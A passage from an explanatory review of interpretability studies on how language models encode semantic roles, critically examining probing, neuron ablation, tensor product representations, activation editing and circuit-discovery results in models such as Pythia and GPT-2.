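However, the stricter test may underestimate the model, which could represent who took the walk and still fail to connect that with the question. A linear layer that scores one token at a time can't compare that token with the question, so the layers below have to do the matching. Those layers learned from running text, not from questions joined to sentences, and a single trainable vector had to adapt them to the new format. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that this bottleneck explains why the two smallest models, which have only two and four layers, showed no gain.

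For the third control, the researchers left the whole model unchanged and trained a linear probe on each layer. The probes scored 10 to 26 F1 on 500 test examples, depending on the layer and the model. In a separate analysis of how the models developed during training, the best layers reached 17.2, 22.5, 26.3 and 30.8 F1, in order of model size.

These scores show that a probe can extract useful information from unmodified hidden states. Most of that information may not depend on context, since probes on the embeddings scored only about 10 points lower than probes on the transformer layers. For the largest model, a probe could therefore get roughly 20 of the 31 points from the words and their positions. The extra 10 points don't by themselves show that training helped, since ELMo's random layers also beat its lexical baseline in the edge probing study.

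The GPT-2 results are another reason to suspect that the format holds scores down. The much smaller model trained on Wikipedia scored 30.8 F1. The versions of GPT-2 with 124 and 355 million parameters were trained on far more text, but their best layers reached only 31.2 and 35.1.

### Removing neurons one role at a time

Griffiths and Musolesi also tested whether particular neurons matter for particular roles. QA-SRL has no role labels, so they ran an automatic PropBank labeller on the sentences and gave each answer the label of the argument it overlapped. They then searched the transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, for neurons whose activity differed between roles, and kept up to 20 per layer. They set the weights of one role's neurons to zero, fine-tuned the resulting model on the questions and tested it on questions about that role.

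This procedure tests whether a model needs those neurons to learn to answer. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points:

| Neurons removed | 0.4 million | 3.2 million | 18.9 million | 57 million | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | −2.9 | −1.9 | +1.9 | +14.4 | 104 |
| Time | −2.4 | −4.9 | −2.4 | −4.9 | 41 |
| Place | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28 |
| Manner | +3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +3.8 | 26 |

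Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that time neurons matter at every model size, while agent neurons help small models and interfere in large ones. They found little or no effect for place and manner, and suggest that these roles either have no specialised neurons or are spread across many neurons.

The evidence for these findings is thin. The question counts in the last column are inferred from the published percentages, which fit a test set of 500. One question out of 41 is 2.4%, so the consistent effect of the time neurons is one or two questions per model. The losses for agents in the two smallest models are three and two questions.

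The models also answered very few of these questions correctly before anyone removed a neuron. The largest model scored 5.4% overall on this set, compared with 65.8 on the full validation data. All the percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions, so this test probably gave no credit for partly correct spans, which may explain some of the difference. For place, no model got more than one question right, so removing neurons could hardly lower the score, and a result of zero there is weak evidence about how the models represent places.

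The rise of 14.4 points for agents is larger. After losing its agent neurons, the biggest model answered 25 of the 104 agent questions correctly, up from 10. But removing the manner neurons from the same model also raised its overall score, from 5.4% to 10.0%, nearly as much as removing the agent neurons did (to 11.2%). The improvement may therefore have little to do with agents. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run, and a different random seed might have given a different result.

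### The same test on GPT-2 and Pythia

The researchers repeated the agent test five times on each of several existing models, including Pythia, a family of open models trained on different text. This time they trained only the answer layer, then removed the neurons and tested the model without further training. This procedure measures whether the model uses the neurons to answer, unlike the first, which measured whether it needs them to learn.

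| Model | Agent neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | −9.4 ± 2.1 | +0.1 ± 0.8 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | −0.8 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.5 |
| Pythia, 70 million | −8.3 ± 1.3 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| Pythia, 160 million | −1.5 ± 1.1 | +0.2 ± 0.5 |
| Pythia, 410 million | +0.5 ± 1.5 | +0.1 ± 0.6 |

In the smallest model of each family, removing the agent neurons clearly hurt answers about agents, while removing random neurons did not. This is the best causal evidence in the study. The effect shrank in larger models of the same family, as in the first experiment.

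The reversal did not replicate. Removing agent neurons from the largest Pythia model changed its score by an amount indistinguishable from zero, so there is no sign that these neurons interfere. Size alone does not explain the pattern either. The Wikipedia-trained models stopped depending on their agent neurons between 3 and 19 million parameters, yet a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters still depended on them heavily. If the limit of 20 neurons per layer applied here too, part of the decline occurred because 20 neurons are a smaller share of a wider layer.

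Time neurons went the other way in GPT-2. Removing them cost the smaller version 0.5 points and the larger one 3.9.

Griffiths and Musolesi interpret the shrinking effect as a shift from concentrated to distributed processing. To support this, they remove whole attention and feed-forward layers one at a time and count how many account for 80% of the total effect on agent questions. The count rises from 2.3 out of 4 in their smallest model to 21.3 out of 48 in the larger GPT-2. As a share of all layers, however, it falls from 58% to 44%, so by that measure processing becomes slightly more concentrated in larger models. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, also report highly localised processing of roles.

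### Agents stand apart and other roles overlap

When the researchers plotted the final layer's activity in two dimensions, the examples with agents formed a partly separate group, while those with patients, times, places and other roles overlapped. Neurons that respond to the same role were only slightly more likely to be active together than neurons that respond to different roles, with average correlations of 0.24 and 0.10.

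A linear probe could still separate the roles that overlap in the plots. The plots show only two dimensions, which capture 19.2% of the variation in the smallest model and 7.3% in the largest, while a probe can use every dimension.

The agent group also does not prove that the models have a general representation of agents. If the plotted activity came from inputs that included the question, as the task requires, most agent examples contained the word *who*. A neuron that detects *who* would then look like an agent neuron, just as one that detects *when* would look like a time neuron. Most of the neurons for agent, place and manner are in the first two layers, where a simple response to a word could appear. Asking both "Who chased someone?" and "Who did someone chase?" about the same sentence would help rule out word detection, because only the first has the agent as its answer.

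### Syntax, training data and size

Griffiths and Musolesi did not probe their models for parts of speech or any other kind of syntax, so their results can't show that roles are harder to read than syntax or that models learn roles later.

In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) ran the edge probing tasks on versions of RoBERTa trained from scratch on 1 million to 1 billion words. They also tested the standard version, trained on about 30 billion words, and an untrained model for comparison. On the syntactic tasks, about 10 million words were enough for 90% of the improvement. Scores on the semantic tasks, which include roles, rose slightly later and were still rising slowly after 100 million words.

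The difference in timing is small, the semantic group also includes tasks such as classifying named entities, and the probes had a hidden layer. But the results suggest that 103 million tokens are enough for a suitable model to learn most of what a role probe detects.

The largest model in the 2026 study probably didn't learn all it could from that text. Its scores were still changing when training ended, and it was trained on only about 1.8 tokens per parameter, compared with the roughly 20 that a widely used rule recommends. Griffiths and Musolesi therefore regard its emergence score as a conservative estimate. That would be true if more training raised only the frozen score, but it would probably raise the fine-tuned score too, so the ratio could rise or fall.

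Zhang and colleagues also found that scores on general language-understanding tests improved fastest after 1 billion words of training data, long after most probe scores had levelled off. One explanation they offer is that a model may encode a feature before it can use it for a task. The same delay could affect role questions, since a frozen model has to use what it encodes about the sentence to answer them.

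Models in use today are far outside the range of this study. Davidov and colleagues say the general-purpose models they tested have hundreds of billions of parameters, thousands of times more than the largest of the four small models. The training data differ even more. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that Llama 3 learned from about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 150,000 times the size of WikiText-103, while a 13-year-old child may have encountered only about 100 million words. The four small models are closer to the child in the amount of text, though not in the kind.

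## How a model might store and use roles

To represent "Mary pushed John", a model has to track which word has which role, since "John pushed Mary" contains the same words and roles. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. Zhang and McCoy (2026) approached it by testing a formula for how language models might store words together with their roles, and Aljaafari and colleagues (2026) by searching for the parts of a model that use roles to predict the next word.

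### Multiplying words by roles

The formula is called a tensor product representation, and Paul Smolensky proposed it in 1990. Each word has a vector **f** (for "filler") and each role has a vector **r**. The representation multiplies every entry of a word's vector by every entry of its role's vector, then adds up the results for all the words:

**h** = Σ **f**ᵢ ⊗ **r**ᵢ

Here is a small example that leaves out the verb. Let Mary be (1, 2), John (2, 1), subject (1, 1) and object (1, −1). Multiplying two vectors of two entries gives four numbers:

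| Part | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary as subject | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| John as object | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum: "Mary pushed John" | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Sum for "John pushed Mary" | 3 | 1 | 3 | −1 |

Adding the two word vectors without roles would give (3, 3) for both sentences. With roles, the sentences differ in b and d.

### Which word is the subject, and which role does Mary have?

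A weighted sum is enough to find the subject. The subject's vector is

((a + b)/2, (c + d)/2)

which gives (1, 2), or Mary, for the first sentence and (2, 1), or John, for the second. The operation works because averaging the two entries of a role vector gives 1 for the subject and 0 for the object, so John's contribution disappears from the first sentence. Similar weights exist for any set of roles, provided that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. A linear probe can then score each candidate word by how well it matches the result.

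Now take the reverse question of which role a given word has. Weighted sums work here too, but each word needs its own:

| Question | Weighted sum | "Mary pushed John" | "John pushed Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Mary the subject? | b + 2d | 1 (yes) | −1 (no) |
| Is John the subject? | 2b + d | −1 (no) | 1 (yes) |

The weights on b and d are the entries of the word's vector. A linear probe trained only on questions about Mary can learn the weights for her vector. If the word varies and the probe receives it as a second input (q₁, q₂), the score has to be q₁b + q₂d, which multiplies one input by the other. A linear probe can't do this, for the same reason it can't solve the *fear* and *frighten* example.

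The reverse question is easier if the vector contains only one word with its role. In the example, the entries of each word's vector add up to 3, so

((a + c)/3, (b + d)/3)

turns "Mary as subject" into (1, 1), the vector for subject, and "John as object" into (1, −1), the vector for object. The same sum works for both words. Applied to the whole sentence, however, it gives (2, 0) whoever did the pushing.

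Many role probes read the argument's own hidden state, where information about that word may dominate. A probe that reads the full stop's hidden state has to use information about all the words at once. So a high score for finding the subject from the full stop isn't comparable with a score for labelling a particular word's role.

This may help explain why the probe in *A Bag of Concepts?* identified the agent almost perfectly for one pair of nouns but failed on new pairs. When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probe on the noun's own hidden state instead of the last token's, it scored 59% to 64% on new pairs. That is above chance, and the maximum may have been only about 75%, because a model that processes text from left to right has the same hidden state for *doctor* in "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer". A probe can therefore do no better than chance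 on the first noun.

### Fitting the formula to language models

Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula to sentences that all had the same pattern as "the actor will see the chef". The sentences used 77 occupations as subjects and objects, and five verbs. They tested three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, using the hidden state of the full stop. They also tested three embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search.

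The fitted version has a matrix W and a constant **b** that convert the products into the model's own vector space:

**h** ≈ W(Σ **f**ᵢ ⊗ **r**ᵢ) + **b**

Training adjusted the word vectors, the role vectors, W and **b** to match the model's hidden states. The formula explained over 90% of the variation in the embedding models' vectors and over 60% in the language models' vectors.

Linear probes recovered the subject, verb and object with high accuracy in all six models. Zhang and McCoy also calculated probe weights from the fitted formula, without training, and these probes did about as well as the trained ones. The calculated probes for subjects and objects share one set of word vectors, so their success suggests that the models store *actor* in a similar way whether it is the subject or the object.

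A good fit doesn't by itself show that the models combine words and roles systematically. With 77 possible subjects, 77 possible objects and five verbs, a model could store 159 unrelated vectors, one for each word in each position, and add up the three for each sentence.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues tested this possibility in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). They left some combinations out when fitting the formula, such as every sentence with *scientist* as the subject, and then checked whether it predicted the missing ones. If the model had an unrelated vector for each combination, the formula could at best match the leftover words to the leftover positions at random, which would be right one time in six with three missing combinations. The formula did substantially better on vectors from the full stops of seven language models, so the models seem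 to reuse their representations of words and positions in new combinations.

### Why a linear probe can still fail

In another experiment, Zhang and McCoy trained small recurrent networks, an older design that reads one item at a time, to copy or reverse lists of six numbers. The networks' output was still correct 99.97% of the time on average when their vectors were replaced with the formula's approximations. Yet in some networks, linear probes were noticeably less accurate at recovering the numbers in certain positions.

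So a linear probe can fail even when the formula describes a vector well enough to reproduce the network's behaviour. This could happen if the role vectors point in nearly the same direction but have different lengths. In the number 37, for instance, the 3 has a weight of 10 and the 7 has a weight of 1. Anyone can recover both digits, but no fixed multiple of a two-digit number always gives its last digit.

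### Subject, first noun or agent

Because every sentence in Zhang and McCoy's study is active and has the same pattern, the subject is always the first noun and, with a verb like *see*, always the one who sees. The results would be the same if the researchers had called their roles "first noun" and "second noun". A passive sentence separates the possibilities:

| Sentence | Mary's place among the nouns | Grammatical function | Semantic role |
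|---|---|---|---|
| Mary pushed John | first | subject | agent |
| John was pushed by Mary | second | object of *by* | agent |

McCoy and colleagues used more varied sentences, including passives and sentences with two clauses. They compared two sets of roles, one based on each word's distance from both ends of the sentence and one based on its syntactic position. Distance fitted the full-stop vectors substantially better in all seven models. They concluded that these vectors mainly store word order. They did not test semantic roles such as agent and patient on these vectors.

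If the full stop stored only word order and a separate mark for passives, a linear probe could not identify the agent across both kinds of sentence. The agent is the first noun in an active sentence and the second in a passive one, so finding it is another exclusive-or problem. That fits Denning and colleagues' weak results when decoding roles across sentence structures.

The results of Dawlah and colleagues suggest that the last token can hold more than separate information about word order and voice. A quarter of their sentences were simple actives and passives, in which the chosen noun was equally often first and second, and equally often agent and patient. With only separate information about order and voice, a linear probe could get at most 75% of these sentences right. Its accuracy on all the sentences was at least 97.5%, so even if all its errors were on the actives and passives, it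 got at least 90% of them right.

The model must therefore have combined order and voice in some form before the probe read the vector. But the combination may be shallow. If the probe only has to choose between *doctor* and *nurse*, a feature that detects the phrase "by the doctor" would identify the agent of many passive sentences, but it would be useless for *driver* and *passenger*.

### What a sum of separate parts leaves out

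The formula also has a limit that affects verbs like *fear* and *frighten*. It adds one term for the subject, one for the verb and one for the object, so no term depends on the subject and the verb together. Consider four sentences:

- Jones feared Smith.
- Smith frightened Jones.
- Smith feared Jones.
- Jones frightened Smith.

Jones is the experiencer in the first two sentences and the stimulus in the last two. According to the formula, the vectors for the first two have the same sum as those for the last two, because both pairs contain the same six terms. A linear probe therefore can't tell whether Jones is the experiencer, though it can easily tell whether he is the subject. A model could avoid this by using experiencer and stimulus as its roles instead of subject and object, but it would first have to combine each noun's position with the verb.

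The unexplained part of the language models' vectors could contain such combinations. Zhang and McCoy's sentences differ only in their subject, verb and object, so any variation that a sum of three terms can't capture must come from interactions between the words. Some of the unexplained variation may also come from an imperfect fit or from requiring subjects and objects to share word vectors. Checking the unexplained part for roles that depend on the verb would be a more direct test for semantic roles than refitting the formula.

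### Editing what a model has stored

A formula that describes a model's vectors is more convincing if it also predicts what happens when researchers change them. Zhang and McCoy gave the language model OLMo-2 prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the correct continuation is *actor*. They copied in hidden states from a prompt about a linguist, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved towards *linguist*. They then repeated the experiment with hidden states calculated from the formula. The two sets of results were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.9998.

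The experiment shows that the formula can calculate the effect of replacing one word with another. It provides little evidence about whether OLMo-2 uses roles, because the model could get the right answer by choosing the occupation that the second sentence hasn't mentioned yet.

McCoy and colleagues changed roles inside the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS. In one test, the model had to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. The researchers subtracted the vector for *polite* as an adjective modifying the object and added the vector for *polite* modifying the subject. After this edit, GPT-OSS usually answered as if the economists were polite. Edits that moved an adjective succeeded 98% of the time, and 31 types of edit across arithmetic, logic, code and language succeeded 90.3% of the time on average.

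Editing a word's hidden states was usually enough to replace it with another word. Moving a word to a different role worked much less well unless the researchers also edited the later tokens that carried information about it. GPT-OSS apparently spreads information about structure over many tokens.

In a further test, edits that followed sentence structure succeeded, while edits that followed only word order mostly failed. This is good evidence that GPT-OSS uses grammatical positions when it rewrites sentences, but the edits don't separate subject from agent.

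Dawlah and colleagues tried a simpler edit on agents and patients. They added a vector for a particular noun, such as *doctor*, at one layer and asked "Who treated someone?" In two of the three models, this shifted the answer towards or away from the doctor. But the doctor's actual role affected the shift no more than it did when they added a vector for someone who wasn't in the sentence. The result is hard to interpret because a separate check of the editing method failed in all three models. A single vector at one layer may also be too small a change if the model spreads role information over many tokens and layers.

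### Looking for role circuits

Aljaafari and colleagues started from the model's attention heads and feed-forward layers instead of its vectors. They looked for circuits, which are sets of these components, and the connections between them, that carry out a particular task. They studied three sizes of Pythia and a version of Llama with about 1 billion parameters.

The researchers gave the models pairs of unfinished sentences that differed only in a preposition:

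| Unfinished sentence | Expected next word | Role |
|---|---|---|
| The courier delivered the package to the | office | Goal |
| The courier delivered the package with the | truck | Instrument |

The researchers kept a pair only if the model ranked the expected word first in both sentences, which left about 6,000 to 8,000 pairs per model. The eight roles were goal, instrument, beneficiary, location, time, source, path and topic. They did not include agent or patient, so the study gives no direct evidence about how models represent who did what to whom. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* did include agents in its neuron removals, but the removals had clear effects only in some small models.

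To find the circuits, the researchers estimated how much each connection contributed to the prediction. For a connection from component u to component v, the score is

score(u → v) = (**z**ᵤ − **z**′ᵤ) · **g**ᵥ

where **z**ᵤ and **z**′ᵤ are the outputs of u for the two sentences. The vector **g**ᵥ measures how sensitive the model's prediction is to small changes in the input to v, averaged over five steps between one sentence and the other. A connection therefore scores highly if the change of preposition alters what it carries and the prediction is sensitive to that alteration. The circuit for each role consists of the 200 connections with the largest scores.

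### How small the circuits are

Aljaafari and colleagues report that 28 components account for 89–92% of the total attribution score, and they conclude that the circuits are highly localised.

The percentage is weaker evidence of concentration than it seems, because it is a share of the attribution inside a circuit that the researchers had already selected. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the final circuits have only 31 to 36 components, so any 28 would account for 78% to 90% of the attribution if it were spread evenly. The detailed results do show some concentration, since the top 20 components account for about 90%, compared with the 56% to 65% expected from an even spread.

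The whole model has only 144 such components, namely 128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward layers. When the researchers drew just the strongest connections, each role's circuit had 18 to 22 components, of which two to seven were attention heads. The other 14 to 16 must be mostly feed-forward layers, so each circuit includes most of the model's feed-forward layers. The attention heads are more selective, but two of them appear in at least seven of the eight circuits and may help predict the noun after any preposition.

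The researchers also compared circuits between models. For each role, they took the 30 most important components or connections in each model and divided the number in common by the number that appeared in either list:

| Models compared | Components in common | Connections in common |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million and 410 million parameters | 24% | 11% |
| Pythia, 14 million and 1 billion | 29% | 12% |
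| Pythia, 410 million and 1 billion | 42% | 17% |
| Pythia and Llama, both about 1 billion | 51% | 14% |

The overlap between models of different sizes is thus 24–42%, and the 51% comes from two models of similar size. Aljaafari and colleagues take the table as a sign that models reuse similar components but connect them differently.

The overlap may be weak evidence about roles, though. The researchers appear to match components by their labels, which for attention heads means the layer and a number within it. Those numbers are arbitrary, so the third head in a layer of Pythia has no special connection with the third head in the same layer of Llama. Feed-forward layers match more easily because each layer of the model has only one. Two 16-layer models whose lists shared all their feed-forward layers and nothing else would have an overlap of 36%. Comparing the overlap for roles with the overlap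 for an unrelated task would show how much of it is specific to roles.

### Roles or prepositions

Within each pair, only the preposition changes, so the circuits may respond to prepositions rather than roles. After "with the", a model could predict a tool or a vehicle without working out what the courier did. In one published example, "The driver sent the wall about the", the expected word is *plan*. The words "about the" make that word likely even though sending a wall has nothing to do with a plan.

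Aljaafari and colleagues tested this by changing the prepositions for two of the roles. For location they used "in the", "at the" and "near the", and for instrument "with the", "using the" and "by the". They measured how much of the full model's performance remained when only each role's circuit was active. For location, this share fell from about 78% to 73%, and for instrument it rose from about 64% to 66%.

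The circuits therefore don't depend on one particular preposition. But *in*, *at* and *near* all suggest a place, so a circuit that had only learned which prepositions go with places would pass the test too. The test also included only the new sentences for which the model still predicted the original word.

A better test would keep the preposition and change the role. "The plumber fixed the pipe with the" calls for an instrument, such as a wrench, while "The plumber discussed the pipe with the" calls for a person. Both use the same preposition, so the model has to use the verb to tell the roles apart. If the instrument circuit were active in the first sentence but not in the second, it would be responding to more than the word *with*.

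Running a circuit by itself is an intervention, whereas the scores used to find it are only estimates. The results are evidence that these components can provide much of the model's ability to choose a suitable noun. They don't show that the model needs these components, because others might be able to do the same thing. Testing whether it needs them requires removing the circuit and measuring how much worse the model performs, but the paper describes this test inconsistently. One definition describes removing the circuit, while the formula elsewhere compares the full model with the circuit alone. A large difference in that comparison would mean that the circuit is incomplete.

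### When the circuits appear

Aljaafari and colleagues followed the circuits through Pythia's 143,000 training steps. They found that the circuits became smaller and more densely connected without any sudden change, and concluded that the circuits emerge gradually. The evidence fits a gradual process but doesn't establish it. For example, the plausible range for when the time circuit changed most sharply ran from step 128 to step 114,000, and noisy measurements could also produce a range that wide.

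The circuits' performance was much less steady than their structure. The beneficiary circuit's performance rose sharply around step 50,000 and then dropped, and the circuit never met the researchers' criterion for being indispensable.

By the same criterion, the instrument circuit became indispensable by step 32 and the time circuit by step 512, which is surprisingly early. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tested the same billion-parameter Pythia model on whether a verb should be singular or plural, and at step 512 the model was still less than 2% accurate. A model at that stage is unlikely to be good at choosing instruments. The circuit score divides by the full model's performance above a baseline, so if the model could barely do the task, small fluctuations would change the score a lot.

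### A circuit for grammar in the same model

Yao and colleagues also provide a comparison for the causal evidence, using sentences such as "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet are". They tested whether each proposed part of the circuit was necessary by replacing its activity with its average value and measuring how much of the model's preference for the correct verb disappeared. They tested whether it was sufficient by replacing its activity with the value from the other sentence and measuring how far the preference moved towards the other verb.

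Pythia learned the task within 2% of its training. The billion-parameter model was 99.0% accurate at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end. The circuit kept changing as training continued. Two attention heads carried the information early on and a third took over later, while the number of neurons needed generally fell. By the end, 18 neurons and one attention head could account for most of the behaviour. This circuit also worked on sentences with relative clauses and on examples from Wikipedia.

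| | Agreement circuit | Role circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Difference within a pair | singular or plural subject | preposition |
| Smallest unit | single neuron | whole attention head or feed-forward layer |
| Main causal tests | averaging the activity and swapping it between sentences | running the circuit alone |
| Test on new material | other sentence types and Wikipedia text | other prepositions, for two roles |

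In both studies, the circuits kept changing after the model could apparently do the task, and they tended to shrink. But the results don't show that grammar needs a smaller circuit than semantic roles do. Each feed-forward layer in this model contains 8,192 neurons, so a circuit of 28 components can include many thousands of them. Aljaafari and colleagues did not test whether a few of those neurons would be enough.

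The swapping test of Yao and colleagues would also work for agents and patients. Researchers could give a model "The lawyer saved the author. The one who needed help was the" and a second version with the two people exchanged, then swap the activity of a few components between the two runs. Swapping a component that carries roles should change the first version's answer from *author* to *lawyer*. The swap should have the same effect when the first sentence is passive, which would rule out a circuit that only tracks subjects or word order.
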